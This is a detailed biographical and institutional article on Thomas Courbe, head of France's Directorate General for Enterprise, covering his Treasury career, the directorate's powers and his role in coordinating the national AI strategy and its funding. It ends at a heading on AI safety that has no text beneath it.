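# Thomas Courbe, France's Director General for Enterprise: career, office and role in AI policy

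## Who is Thomas Courbe, and what career led to the DGE?

Thomas Courbe (born 1972) is a French armaments engineer and senior civil servant. Since 27 August 2018 he has headed the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), the economy ministry directorate that designs and carries out policy for business, industry and the digital economy, including AI. He had previously worked on military aircraft at the defence ministry for seven years, then spent most of the next sixteen years at the Treasury (DG Trésor), the economy ministry's directorate for economic policy, finance and international economic relations.

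### How France makes its senior officials

Many senior French civil servants attended the grandes écoles, selective institutions outside the ordinary university system. Students usually enter by competitive examination after two years of preparatory classes. Some graduates then join a state corps, a body of officials with its own entry rules and ranks. Members normally belong to their corps for their whole career, whichever ministry they work in, so their rank and job can change independently. Courbe belongs to the armaments engineering corps, whose members train for defence technology but may also serve elsewhere in the state.

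Senior members of this corps count as general officers. The *Décret du 18 juin 2018 portant affectations d'officiers généraux* (2018), published in the Journal officiel, the state's official gazette, lists some of their postings. One engineer of Courbe's present rank, *ingénieur général* second class, went to the French embassy in Canberra as special adviser on the Australian submarine programme. Another, one class higher, took charge of a department for industrial affairs and economic intelligence.

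A ministry's central directorates do its permanent work. At the Treasury, the basic unit is the office (*bureau*), which covers one subject or region. Several offices make up a sub-directorate, several sub-directorates make up a service, and the director general oversees the services. People change posts every few years. Le Moci, a French magazine for exporters, reported one reshuffle in which the deputy head of the office for military, aeronautical and naval affairs became its head, and the outgoing head left to direct the French economic service in Algiers.

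Each minister also has a cabinet, a personal staff of advisers separate from the permanent administration. These advisers pass the minister's wishes to the directorates and filter what the directorates send back. Their jobs end when the minister leaves, but working in a cabinet shows officials how political decisions are made and often leads to a higher post. Christophe Lecourtier had followed this kind of path when a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, examined his nomination to lead the French development agency. He had worked in the economy ministry's foreign trade directorate, in ministers' cabinets, at the export agency Ubifrance, and abroad.

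Courbe's career is typical of people who rise high in the Treasury, except that he started out in aircraft. Most of the others have come from the École nationale d'administration, the former school for general administrators.

### From fighter aircraft to the Treasury

Courbe graduated from SUPAERO, the aerospace engineering grande école in Toulouse, and in 1995 joined the DGA, the defence ministry's procurement agency. The Ministère de l'Économie's official CV, *COURBE Thomas*, lists his first job there as *responsable de programmes d'avions de combat en service*, a manager of programmes for combat aircraft already in service. English biographies, such as the World Policy Conference's *Thomas Courbe*, describe the job as head of fighter aircraft programmes, which sounds more senior than the French title and would be a lot of responsibility for a 23-year-old.

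Managing aircraft in service means keeping a fleet flying and up to date by ordering upgrades and spare parts and holding manufacturers to cost and schedule. Courbe's CV does not specify which aircraft he managed, but the French air force was then flying the Mirage 2000 and the Jaguar, among others, while the Rafale was still in development. In 2000 he became *chef de cabinet* to the director in charge of the DGA's aircraft programmes, and he stayed for two years. Despite the title, he worked in a senior official's private office rather than a minister's cabinet, in a role that involves organising the director's work and following up decisions.

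Courbe changed direction in 2002, moving to the Treasury as deputy head of its Asia office and then becoming head of its Africa-Maghreb office. Such offices follow a region's economies and prepare the French position for ministers' meetings and negotiations. Le Moci, reporting a later appointment, described a neighbouring office that handled monetary and financial relations with the franc zone (the African countries whose currencies have a fixed link to France's) and coordinated economic and trade analysis of sub-Saharan Africa. In 2004 the Treasury absorbed the ministry's foreign trade directorate, where Lecourtier had started. From then on a single directorate handled both foreign governments' debts to France and French companies' sales abroad, and Courbe's next posts alternated between the two.

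The official CV has no entry between 2004 and 2006. Other published biographies don't fill this gap, because they list the next post directly after the Africa-Maghreb office and give no dates.

In 2006 Courbe took over the Treasury's office for aeronautical, military and naval affairs, where his earlier training was clearly useful. Buyers of airliners, warships and fighter jets usually pay over many years with borrowed money. Banks that lend to foreign airlines or governments want protection against default, but private insurers often decline the largest, longest or politically riskiest deals, so the state guarantees some of them. It charges a premium and, if the buyer defaults, covers most of the loss with public money. Officials must judge whether each sale is worth that risk, which takes some knowledge of both the product and the buyer's finances.

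### The Paris Club

Courbe next became secretary general of the Paris Club, which deals with countries that have stopped paying their debts or are about to. He held the post from 2007 to 2009, according to Groupe Renault's *Renault Board of Directors proposes the appointment of Mr. Thomas Courbe* (2018). While in that post, he also ran the Treasury's office for international debt.

The Paris Club is an informal group of creditor governments that looks for coordinated and lasting solutions when a country cannot repay what it owes them. Suppose a country owes ten governments €1 billion each and can repay only half of the total. If one government cancels its claim, the money it gives up goes largely to the other nine, and the debtor still cannot repay them in full. Each creditor therefore has a reason to wait for the others to act first. The Club addresses this problem by having all its members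 grant relief together and on the same terms.

Typically, the debtor first agrees an economic programme with the International Monetary Fund, whose figures show how much relief the country needs. The creditors then meet in Paris, compare their claims and settle on terms by consensus. They may postpone payments, stretch them over a longer period or cancel part of the debt. They record the terms in the Agreed Minutes, which have no legal force, so each creditor government then signs a separate agreement with the debtor to put the terms into effect. The debtor also undertakes to seek comparable terms from its other creditors, including private banks, so that the relief from the Club's members is not simply used to repay those creditors.

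The French Treasury provides the Club's secretariat, and its director general traditionally chairs the Club. The secretary general mostly does preparatory work, which includes reconciling the creditors' figures, sounding out their positions and drafting terms they can all accept. No biography credits Courbe with a particular debt agreement, but he spent two years in the job brokering deals among governments in a body that decides by consensus.

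In 2009 he moved up a level to lead the Treasury's sub-directorate for bilateral economic relations, which includes regional offices like the two where he had worked in 2002–2004. He held the post for about a year. English versions of his CV call it "deputy director", a misleading translation of *sous-directeur*, which means the head of a sub-directorate.

### In the ministers' cabinets

After years of preparing trade files for ministers, Courbe became director of Pierre Lellouche's cabinet in November 2010, under President Nicolas Sarkozy. Lellouche was secretary of state for foreign trade, a junior minister attached to the economy ministry. Courbe led the cabinet's staff, dealt with the directorates in Lellouche's name and decided which questions needed the minister's attention.

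He was also deputy director of the cabinet of the minister for the economy, finance and industry, first under Christine Lagarde and then under François Baroin. The CV lists the two jobs under a single pair of dates, but Le Moci reported in September 2015 that he held them one after the other. If the magazine was right, he must have moved to the senior minister's staff within about eight months, because Lagarde left the government for the International Monetary Fund in the summer of 2011. A deputy director in that cabinet deals with far more than trade, since the minister's work also includes the budget, banks, taxation and, in 2011, the euro crisis. There is no record of which of these subjects Courbe handled.

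This was the most political period of Courbe's career, and it ended in May 2012 when the Socialist François Hollande defeated Sarkozy. By July Courbe was secretary general of the Treasury, and in 2015 Hollande's government promoted him again. He kept being promoted under presidents of different parties, as one would expect of a career official rather than a party loyalist.

### Second in command at the Treasury

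As the directorate's secretary general, Courbe had the rank of head of service and was also responsible for human resources, so his work covered staff, money and organisation more than economic policy. The job was useful preparation for running a directorate.

On 2 September 2015 the council of ministers made him deputy director general. He succeeded Sandrine Duchêne, who was leaving for the insurer Axa, but did not take on all her duties. Her role as the ministries' chief economist went to Michel Houdebine, and Courbe apparently did not replace her as head of international relations either. The finance and economy ministries announced jointly, in a statement quoted by Le Moci, that he would steer the directorate alongside its director general, Bruno Bézard. A June 2026 organisation chart from DG Trésor (2026) still includes both posts Courbe had held, secretary general and deputy director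 general.

Bézard left in May 2016 for Cathay Capital, a Franco-Chinese investment firm, and Odile Renaud-Basso took over. Courbe stayed on as deputy. During this period he also sat on the board of Dexia, the Franco-Belgian bank that both states had rescued after the financial crisis. Groupe Renault's *2020 Universal Registration Document* lists that term as ending in 2018.

Of Courbe's policy work, the reform of state support for exporters drew the most outside attention. In July 2018 the magazine Le Moci wrote that he had played a leading role for the Treasury in carrying out the reforms since 2015, and it singled out two of them.

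The better known one concerned the export guarantees that Courbe had encountered at the aeronautical office. For decades the state had left their management to Coface, a credit insurer, which handled applications and claims while the state bore the risk. By then Coface was a listed company, running the public scheme alongside its own commercial insurance business. At the start of 2017 Bpifrance, the public investment bank, took over the management. It already lent to and invested in smaller French companies, so an exporter could now apply to one public institution for both a loan and a guarantee. The state still bore the loss if a foreign buyer defaulted.

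The other reform brought Business France, the state agency that helps companies sell abroad, closer to the chambers of commerce and industry, which had their own export advisers in the French regions. Before that, a small company looking for its first foreign customer faced two networks with overlapping services.

Courbe shared responsibility for both reforms. Transferring a public guarantee scheme requires decisions by ministers and parliament, and Le Moci describes Courbe as organising the execution. That was still most of the difficulty, because the scheme had to move from one institution to another without interrupting cover for very large contracts.

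### The appointment of 2018

A council of ministers chaired by President Emmanuel Macron appointed Courbe to head the DGE on Friday 6 July 2018, shortly after Le Moci's confidential newsletter had tipped him for the post. According to the official communiqué, the Présidence de la République's *Conseil des ministres du 6 juillet 2018* (2018), the minister for the economy and finance, Bruno Le Maire, proposed the appointment, which took effect on 27 August. The ministry's CV and Groupe Renault's October 2018 announcement give the same starting date.

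Under Article 13 of the French constitution, the council of ministers appoints the directors of central administrations, with no competitive examination or vote in parliament. The Ministère des Armées' *Décret du 11 juillet 2018 portant nomination d'un directeur* (2018), which appointed a director in another ministry five days later, cites a 1985 decree on senior posts that the government fills at its discretion. The government can also replace a director general at its discretion. Courbe would keep his rank in the armaments corps if he lost the DGE job.

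Courbe succeeded Pascal Faure, who had run the directorate for six years. He also became commissioner for strategic information and economic security, a role Jean-Baptiste Carpentier had given up in January. On 5 October 2018, Faure resigned from the board of Renault, the carmaker in which the state is a large shareholder, and the board co-opted Courbe the same day to represent the state for the rest of Faure's term.

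Le Maire's reasons for choosing Courbe are not public. Le Moci attributed the choice to Courbe's "export fibre", and expected him to give the DGE a more international outlook and perhaps to promote French arms sales. His CV supports this explanation, though a magazine for exporters would naturally favour it. From 2002 on, nearly every post with a policy subject concerned foreign economies, foreign debts or foreign customers. None of these posts was in digital policy or had any evident connection to AI.

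Courbe was still director general in 2026. He signed the editorial of the DGE's *Rapport d'activité 2025* under that title, and official pages from the middle of the year listed him in the post. There was no sign of a successor by early December, so he was very probably still in office then. That would put his tenure at more than eight years, two more than Faure's.

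## What does the DGE do, and what can its head decide?

The DGE advises ministers on business policy and carries out their decisions. Its director general runs an administration of about 1,100 people and influences which options reach the ministers, but cannot pass laws, set the budget or sign decrees.

### Legal basis

The directorate took roughly its present form on 12 January 2009, when the government merged three directorates by decree into the directorate general for competitiveness, industry and services (DGCIS). One of the three was already called the Direction générale des entreprises. Another covered tourism, and the third covered commerce, crafts, services and the liberal professions, according to DGCIS's *Bilan 2008 Objectifs 2009*. The Ministère de l'Économie, de l'Industrie et du Numérique's *Décret no 2014-1048 du 15 septembre 2014* restored the shorter name. Manuel Valls signed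 the decree as prime minister, and Emmanuel Macron, then economy minister, countersigned it.

The 2014 decree also changed the directorate's tasks. The DGCIS had proposed and carried out policies, but the DGE must also evaluate them, so it partly assesses its own work. The decree replaced the phrase "information technologies" with "digital economy", which now covers AI, though the decree does not mention it.

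The DGE leads on industry, the digital economy, commerce, crafts, tourism and services, where it draws up, carries out and evaluates state policy. In other fields, including competitiveness and France's appeal to investors, it only "contributes" (*concourt*) to policy, alongside other administrations.

At the start of 2026 the DGE served two ministers. One was responsible for the economy, finance, and industrial, energy and digital sovereignty, and the other for small businesses, commerce, crafts, tourism and purchasing power.

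### Services and staff

The DGE's 2025 activity report gives a staff of 674 in the central administration and 409 in the regions. Most of the central staff work in four policy services:

- The industry service follows manufacturing sectors such as chemicals, health products and vehicles. It also includes the unit for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.
- The digital economy service covers telecoms networks, electronics, software, space and the regulation of online platforms.
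- The local economy service deals with shops, crafts, restaurants, tourism and the chambers of commerce.
- The service for competitiveness, innovation and business development handles support for innovation, technical standards, economic studies, and European and international work.

A fifth service, SISSE, deals with economic security, and a general secretariat runs the organisation. A few small units report directly to the director general, including the national AI coordinator and PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation.

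The regional staff work in the state's regional economic services, under the prefects who represent the government there. Courbe can agree priorities with these services, but he shares authority over them.

### Six levers

The DGE has six levers, the first of which is financial support. In September 2025, for example, it began a €14.9 million trial to help pay for the work when households and very small firms must dig up their own land to connect to fibre. Some need to do this because the operator Orange plans to close its copper telephone network by 2030. The trial runs until January 2027 and should show whether a permanent scheme is needed. Much larger sums come from France 2030, the state's investment plan, which has provided nearly €1.5 billion for the space industry alone.

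At the European level, the DGE often works by persuading the European Commission to write or change a rule. In 2025, carmakers faced EU fines if the cars they sold emitted too much carbon dioxide on average. After talks with manufacturers and several other governments, the DGE warned the Commission that the fines would do serious economic damage and asked for more time. In March 2025 the Commission decided to average the targets over three years, so that a manufacturer could make up for a bad year with a better one. Others had also asked for a change, so the DGE was only partly responsible for the decision.

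The third lever, protection and control, includes checking that foreign buyers of French companies keep their promises to the state. SISSE coordinates these checks.

The DGE's regulatory work includes postal services. The state must designate a company to provide the universal postal service, the basic service available to everyone in the country. The DGE managed the designation process for 2026–2036, which selected La Poste, the existing operator. Three decrees made the choice official after favourable opinions from the Conseil d'État and the Conseil constitutionnel, France's highest administrative and constitutional courts.

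Local action depends on the regional services. In 2025 their staff closely followed 115 projects to cut industrial emissions, from planning to completion. If all succeed, they could save nine million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent between 2025 and 2030.

Labels are the DGE's cheapest tool, since the state mainly provides official recognition. About 1,300 firms with rare craft or industrial skills hold the *Entreprise du patrimoine vivant* ("living heritage company") label. The DGE promotes it through exhibitions and open days, and the firms can use it to show customers the quality of their work.

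### Economic security

When Courbe was appointed, Le Moci wrote that as commissioner for strategic information and economic security he would have to improve how the state organised its economic intelligence. SISSE, the service that does this work, protects companies, technologies and research laboratories that the state considers strategic.

The work usually starts with an alert. It may concern an unwanted takeover attempt by a foreign group, an attempt to get a company's confidential data, a cyberattack, pressure on staff, or an effort to shape technical standards against a company's interests. Each region has a delegate who warns local firms about the risks, picks up alerts and helps deal with them.

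SISSE then chooses a response to suit the threat. It can offer a company DIAGSECO, a self-assessment tool for finding weak points. If a foreign authority demands sensitive documents, SISSE can use the "blocking" law of 1968, which restricts what French companies may hand over for use in foreign proceedings. Companies can cite the law when they refuse a request or ask for it to go through official channels.

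The state has a stronger tool for takeovers. Foreign investors need the economy minister's permission to buy into certain sensitive activities, and the minister can attach conditions, such as keeping production or research in France. In 2025 SISSE coordinated more than 110 checks, some on paper and some on site, on whether investors were keeping their commitments.

SISSE handled about 750 alerts in the same year. The DGE's report doesn't say how serious they were or how they ended, so the figure doesn't show how well SISSE performed. The DGE also cites a report on economic security that Geoffroy Roux de Bézieux, a former head of the employers' federation Medef, gave the French president in late 2024. According to the DGE, he found SISSE effective and ranked the French system among the most advanced in Europe.

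Courbe's two roles can conflict, because as director general he is supposed to make France attractive to investors, while as commissioner he has to be suspicious of some of them. One practical argument for combining the jobs is that the DGE's industry specialists know which suppliers would be hard to replace. Combining them also means that one official often has to weigh the investment against the risk before a minister sees the file.

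### Working by project

Since 2019 the DGE has organised much of its work as projects, each with measurable objectives, deliverables, staff and a timetable, instead of assigning it all to offices with permanent subjects. Managers review the projects every six months, and a support unit helps the teams that need it. One project aims to bring data centres to France, which involves land, electricity and telecoms, and no single office covers all three.

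The DGE was under pressure to reorganise before Courbe arrived. In its report on the 2018 budget, the Sénat noted that the directorate's staff numbers were still falling steadily and that it would have to organise itself differently. The Assemblée nationale's report on the 2019 budget then called for a reorganisation around new strategic priorities. In his first editorial, in the DGE's *Rapport d'activité 2018*, Courbe announced that the directorate was adapting. The Assemblée nationale's report on the 2020 budget described the reorganisation as "exemplary", although it was still very new.

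By the second half of 2025 the DGE counted more than 400 projects, a third of them begun since February. It had fewer than two central staff members per project, so either many projects are small or people work on several at once. The support unit helped about 50 of the projects during the year.

Courbe wrote in his editorial for 2025 that the DGE had completed its move to an agile, project-based administration, as the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, had pointed out. The audit covered the years 2017 to 2023, so it began before his appointment. The DGE's summary quotes the court on the directorate's "remarkable evolution" and reports three main grounds for praise:

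- The DGE had reacted quickly and effectively to the health and energy crises, helped by project working.
- It prepared projects carefully and reviewed them rigorously.
- Its new staffing policy let it move people quickly to strategic projects.

This is good evidence that the auditors approved of the method. But the DGE wrote the summary itself, in a report meant to present its work well, and the summary contains no criticisms or recommendations. The court's audits nearly always include some, so the summary is a poor guide to the auditors' overall verdict.

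The court was more reserved about the results of French industrial policy. Its first president, Pierre Moscovici, presented a separate inquiry into ten years of public policy for industry to the finance committee on 28 November 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 054* (2024). The inquiry's title called the results "still fragile". It covered the work of many ministers and public bodies, so it is not a verdict on Courbe, but a directorate's good management of its projects does not ensure that the policies they serve achieve much.

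### Where the director general's authority ends

Courbe has the most freedom inside the directorate, where he can start or stop projects, move staff between them and decide what advice to send to ministers. Under a 2005 decree, the heads of central directorates may also sign most documents in their field on a minister's behalf, including ministerial orders but not decrees. The minister keeps the authority and can take back any decision.

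The DGE (2025) acknowledges this hierarchy in its press release, describing its work as carried out "under the impetus" of its ministers. Changing the directorate's missions requires a decree signed by the prime minister, as in 2014.

In European negotiations, Courbe's staff can draft and argue for a position, but they speak for the government. When ministries disagree, the general secretariat for European affairs, which works for the prime minister, settles France's position. The DGE also coordinated France's position for the European Space Agency's ministerial council in Bremen in November 2025, where France committed €3.6 billion. A director general can recommend such a sum, but committing it is a political decision.

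Parliament decides on legislation and funding. In late 2025 the DGE was preparing a minimum age for social media, which needed a law. The budget for 2019, Courbe's first full year in office, shows how little control he has over funding. The government proposed a 13.16% cut to new spending commitments in the programme that funds much of the DGE's work. The Assemblée nationale reduced the cut to 10.90%, which the Sénat still considered particularly heavy. The programme also funds the directorate for competition and consumer protection, so the cut did not apply to the DGE alone.

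Members of parliament can also question Courbe about his work. On 5 June 2025 he appeared before an inquiry into the obstacles to reindustrialisation, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 50* (2025) records. Witnesses before such inquiries must attend and testify under oath. Courbe shares responsibility for industrial policy with other officials, including the head of the general secretariat for European affairs and an official from the committee that helps companies in difficulty, who both appeared at the same session.

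### The seat on Renault's board

Courbe also took part in the state's work as a shareholder, through the Renault seat he had taken over from Faure. Renault's documents confirm that he took the seat in 2018. Some stock-market listings say 2019, apparently because he took a second seat that year. Zonebourse, a stock-market directory, lists him at the listed parent company, Renault SA, from 2018 and at its subsidiary Renault SAS from 2019.

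Groupe Renault's registration document for 2020 lists Courbe as a "Director representing the French State" and a member of the board's strategy committee. It also describes him, more precisely, as a director "appointed upon proposal of the French State", since the state chose the candidate and the shareholders voted on the appointment. In February 2021 the board proposed renewing his term for four years (Groupe Renault, 2021).

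That term ended with the general meeting of 30 April 2025, a date given in Renault's *Representatives of Nissan in the Board of Directors* (2025). The state proposed Constance Maréchal-Dereu to replace him, according to a company release carried by The Manila Times (2025), and Renault Group's *Presentation of the Board of Directors* now lists her as a director. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* of her testimony to an inquiry into redundancy plans shows that she already headed the DGE's industry service at the time, so the seat stayed within the directorate.

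## How did AI become part of Courbe's job?

AI became a large part of Courbe's job in March 2020, when the government moved the national AI coordinator from the prime minister's services into the DGE. The coordinator runs the national AI strategy across ministries. Until then the DGE had handled only the strategy's business side, which received far less money than planned. The DGE's role grew again in 2025, when the government made AI use by ordinary companies a priority.

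### A strategy built on research

President Macron announced France's AI strategy in March 2018, five months before Courbe took over the DGE. The mathematician Cédric Villani had just delivered a report on what France should do about AI. Macron's four priorities were research and higher education, open data, support for the industries that AI would change most, and ethical rules.

Research received nearly half of what the state committed in the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, according to the Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The money paid for four interdisciplinary AI institutes, research chairs, doctoral contracts and the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. Research spending was budgeted at €445 million but reached €588 million, while none of the €128 million planned for university courses below doctoral level was spent.

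The DGE was in charge of the economic strand, which the government presented in July 2019. The state had planned to spend €390 million on it but committed only €114 million. Two large programmes, one on medical diagnosis and one on making AI systems secure and certifiable, lost momentum when the people coordinating them left. A smaller programme, the "Challenges IA", helped ten companies and seven public bodies try out AI. The DGE evaluated it and found that the organisations later adopted the technology in only about one case in ten, because nobody had rigorously tested whether it was robust enough for the intended use.

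### From the prime minister's services to the DGE

The first coordinator, Bertrand Pailhès, held the post from February 2018 to November 2019. He worked in the interministerial digital directorate, a service of the prime minister that oversees the state's computer systems. The OECD says the coordinator reports to the prime minister, which fits this early arrangement but has been out of date since 2020.

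The Cour des comptes attributes the move to the growing importance of industry and of spreading AI through the economy. This makes sense, since the digital directorate dealt mainly with other government bodies, while the DGE already worked with manufacturers, software firms and telecoms operators. The government had already asked Inria, the national computer science institute, to coordinate research in June 2019, and it added higher education in 2024. Courbe's directorate therefore took over coordination of the whole strategy but did not control research, its most expensive part.

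Renaud Vedel became coordinator on 9 March 2020, according to the AI news site ActuIA, which reported his next appointment in September 2022. On 26 January 2023 the French government (2023) named Guillaume Avrin coordinator and explicitly attached him to the director general of the DGE, which made Courbe his superior. Avrin, an engineer with a doctorate in robotics and neuroscience, had run the AI section of the national metrology and testing laboratory, where he developed methods for evaluating intelligent machines.

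The coordinator has a broad remit but essentially only one member of staff, a deputy. The DGE advertised that post in April 2025 (*Adjoint(e) au coordonnateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). The coordinator chairs two monthly committees, which bring together the ministries and agencies involved, track spending and prepare new projects. A project then goes to a wider committee on digital investment, and the general secretariat for investment, which runs France 2030 for the prime minister, signs the formal decision.

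Anything above €15 million also needs the approval of France 2030's executive committee and of the prime minister, which takes several months. The committee consists of the heads of the central directorates concerned, presumably including Courbe when AI is on the agenda. He can influence a large AI project through the coordinator who prepares it and through this committee, but he cannot approve it alone.

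### What the two phases cost

The government announced the second phase on 8 November 2021, and most of its programmes started in 2023 or later. Published figures for both phases vary widely, largely because they measure different stages of spending. The state first sets aside ("programmes") money for a purpose, then commits it to particular recipients, and pays them later, often over several years.

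| | First phase (2018–2022) | Second phase (2023–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | €1.5 billion | €2.1–2.2 billion, including €1.5 billion from the state |
| Programmed by the state | €1,527 million | €1,055 million |
| Committed by the state | €1,272 million | €830 million by 30 June 2025 |
| Paid by the state | No reliable total | €289 million by 30 June 2025 |

The government usually gives a figure of €1.5 billion for the first phase, which matches what it programmed, but some official publications give €1.85 billion. The Cour des comptes attributes the largest discrepancies to general funds for innovation, public-sector reform and training, which paid for AI along with much else. The higher figure probably includes more of this general money. The €1,272 million is also approximate, because nobody kept complete accounts at the time and the administrations responsible had great difficulty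 reconstructing them for the auditors.

The €2.2 billion in the French government's press release on Avrin's appointment was the total for the second phase, including money from other funders. The auditors put that total at €2.1 billion, of which the state was to provide €1.5 billion. In 2023 the government moved money around within France 2030, and the state's share fell by almost a third, to €1,055 million. The auditors describe this in their summary as "€1.1 billion invested", but by the middle of 2025 the state had paid out only 27% of the programmed sum.

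Slow procedures explain much of the delay. The largest programme, a network of nine university centres called IA Clusters, was part of the November 2021 announcement, but the state committed the first money to it only three years later. By then the government had cut the programme's budget from €450 million to €360 million and its duration from seven years to five.

Two other totals can mislead. The senators Michallet and Garnier (2026), in *L'entreprise 5.0*, put the cost of the two phases at €2.4 billion, which adds money committed in the first phase to money only planned for the second. The auditors cite €3.4 billion committed to AI across all of France 2030 by the end of 2024, but this includes AI projects in other strategies, such as those for electronics and health.

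### A shift in aims more than in spending

The second phase was meant to bring AI into the wider economy, which is the DGE's field. The original plan had three aims: training and research; AI that is frugal, trustworthy or built into devices; and wider use. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the government added generative AI, a field in which France then depended almost entirely on foreign technology, and funded it with money from other programmes.

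Research and higher education still received 65% of the programmed budget. Direct help for companies adopting AI received €10 million, about 1%, all of it for a scheme called IA Booster. The DGE launched the scheme in June 2023 and Bpifrance runs it. A company can start with free online training, then pay part of the cost of a consultant who looks for uses of AI in its business, and later pay for help choosing a product.

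The government had planned €25 million for IA Booster but cut it in 2023, reasoning that investing in promising French AI companies would spread the technology further. By the time of the audit, about 700 firms had begun the consultant's diagnosis and about 120 had moved to the next step. The diagnosis found simple, inexpensive uses of AI every time, so the advice seems to have been useful. But the coordinator's team considered the results mixed, because individual consulting is hard to extend to very large numbers of firms. By the senators' count, France has about 159,000 small and medium-sized companies and 4.3 million very small ones.

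Some of the DGE's other work on adoption cost little because it mostly involved sharing information. In early 2025, for example, the directorate asked organisations to describe how they used AI, and nearly 600 replied. It planned to publish proven uses in an online observatory, hoping companies would copy their competitors.

### The Paris summit

The third phase of the strategy began in February 2025 with a meeting of ministers on AI, days before the international AI Action Summit in Paris. In his editorial for the French government's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the prime minister cited the sudden arrival of the Chinese company DeepSeek and called for a European awakening. The new phase prioritised computing power, talent, faster adoption and trustworthy AI.

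The DGE worked on the summit's economic side. It supported the Business Day on 11 February, which brought more than 3,000 business people and others to Station F, a start-up campus in Paris. The government used the event to launch a network of "AI ambassadors", who later became part of its adoption plan.

The DGE includes the €109 billion of investment announced at the summit among its key figures for 2025. Investors, mostly private and many of them foreign, promised to spend this money in France over several years, largely on data centres. One project, a joint venture between Bpifrance, an Emirati fund and two AI companies, would create a campus with a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. The total is about a hundred times the state's budget for the second phase, so comparing the two is little help in understanding public policy.

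Nor does it show how much investors have spent. In March 2025 the foreign affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale asked Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, how she would follow up the summit's commitments. Some projects seem to be going ahead. Michallet and Garnier report that France attracted $69 billion of foreign investment in data centres in 2025, more than twice what the United States attracted, but it is unclear how much of this overlaps with the €109 billion.

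### "Osez l'IA"

On 1 July 2025 Chappaz launched "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI"), described in the French government's *Le plan pour diffuser l'IA dans toutes les entreprises* (2025). By then her post was attached to the economy ministry, which the DGE serves. The government wants all large companies, half of very small ones, and 80% of small, medium-sized and mid-sized ones to use AI by 2030, the last figure up from 13% at the start, according to the plan.

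The plan has three parts:

- Awareness: ambassadors with practical experience of AI give demonstrations, answer questions and direct firms to sources of help.
- Training: an online academy and other courses should reach 15 million working people by 2030.
- Support: companies can get subsidised consulting and state-guaranteed loans, and a separate call for projects, "Pionniers de l'IA", funds riskier research.

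The government first planned for 300 ambassadors and had selected more than 500 by April 2026, according to senators Michallet and Garnier. They say awareness campaigns reached more than 35,000 companies in 2025. The DGE's figure is 29,208 firms, reached through the chambers of commerce and the chambers of trades. The senators credit the chambers of commerce and France Num, a state programme that helps small firms go digital, so the two figures probably cover different networks. Both figures count firms that heard about AI, whether or not they then used it.

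The DGE cites an annual survey by France Num, a programme it runs, which found that 26% of very small, small and medium-sized firms used AI in 2025, double the share in 2024. The growth is probably real, since generative AI was spreading quickly everywhere, but the plan could not have caused much of it in the few months after its July launch.

The strategy's own indicators are lower. They show that 7% of firms with more than ten employees use AI adapted to their needs and 15% use standard AI products. These indicators count AI that companies use in their processes, which is a stricter test than whether anyone in a firm uses AI at all. The 2030 targets are 20% and 40%, respectively.

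The senators think it will be hard to reach the training target, which they equate with 3.75 million companies in four years. France 2030 is contributing €15 million to the plan, about one euro for each person to be trained. The chambers, Bpifrance and existing training programmes would have to supply nearly all of the remaining money and staff.

"Pionniers de l'IA" has a much larger planned budget of €100 million. Inria and Bpifrance run it, and funding comes in three stages: up to €200,000 to test an idea, up to €800,000 to build a demonstrator, and €3–8 million to deploy it. Projects must pass a new selection before each stage, which should stop the state from spending heavily on weak ones. In February 2026 the DGE announced the first 23 winners, who will share €10 million. They include Entalpic, which uses AI to look for new battery materials, and Raidium, which is developing a system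 to help radiologists diagnose faster.

### How well did the state steer the strategy?

The Cour des comptes credits the strategy with several achievements. France rose from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index, an international ranking, between September 2024 and September 2025. In 2025 France had more than 1,000 AI start-ups, twice as many as in 2021. Many people in the field told the auditors that one of the strategy's main benefits was the network of researchers, companies and investors built by Inria, Bpifrance and successive coordinators. Some of this would have happened without the strategy, and the auditors do not try to separate its effect from that of the worldwide AI boom.

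They are much more critical of how the strategy was managed. More than twenty bodies were directly involved in the first phase, some with poorly defined roles. Officials gradually stopped tracking indicators of progress and did not introduce new ones until 2024. The government launched the second phase without evaluating the first, and the third without a thorough evaluation of either. Schools, public administration and most companies received too little attention, although Villani's report had raised many of these issues in 2018.

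The auditors' first recommendation is to move AI coordination out of Courbe's directorate. A general secretariat for AI would replace the coordinator, report directly to the prime minister and have its own budget, a proper team and authority over the other bodies involved. The DGE would keep the part of the policy that concerns companies. The auditors argue that AI now affects nearly every area of government, so the state can no longer treat it as one France 2030 strategy among many.

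The present arrangement has some advantages. For instance, the DGE also runs the electronics strategy, so its staff could design a joint call for projects on AI built into devices. The coordinator was also first based in the prime minister's services, and the start was still complicated. But a coordinator with one deputy, working inside one ministry, is badly placed to settle disagreements with the ministries for education or health. The staff and authority that the auditors propose would probably matter more than the move.

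In April 2026, the AI ministry accepted part of the criticism in a written answer to Michallet and Garnier. It agreed that companies' adoption of AI had not been central to the strategy and that existing schemes were too small, but defended the earlier spending on research as essential groundwork. It said that direct support for companies must now come first, which would favour the DGE's side of the strategy.

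The auditors had asked the government to create the secretariat by the end of 2025, but it did not. The DGE's organisation chart of January 2026 still includes the coordinator's post, which was empty at the time. Avrin had left in June 2025, according to ActuIA's *Guillaume Avrin steps down as national AI coordinator and joins Arlequin AI*, or in July, according to the senators. His successor arrived only in March 2026. The senators write that nobody steered the strategy in between, and call this surprising for a national priority.

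The first "Pionniers de l'IA" winners emerged during the vacancy, so work did not stop completely. The AI ministry also had a political head, Anne Le Hénanff. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 41* (2026) records that deputies questioned her about her plans on 13 January 2026. But the coordinator, who reported to Courbe, chaired the committees that kept the ministries' work aligned. The public record does not show how Courbe covered for the missing coordinator.

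In June 2026 the government announced another €655 million for AI from France 2030. This was a substantial change, because the auditors had found the third phase's initial funding far below that of the first two. The following month the opposition deputy Antoine Valentin sent the AI minister a written question, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, requesting a target-by-target account of the first two phases. He also asked which decisions the government had delayed or failed to take during the eight months without a coordinator.

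## What is the DGE's part in AI safety, and what has Courbe said about AI?

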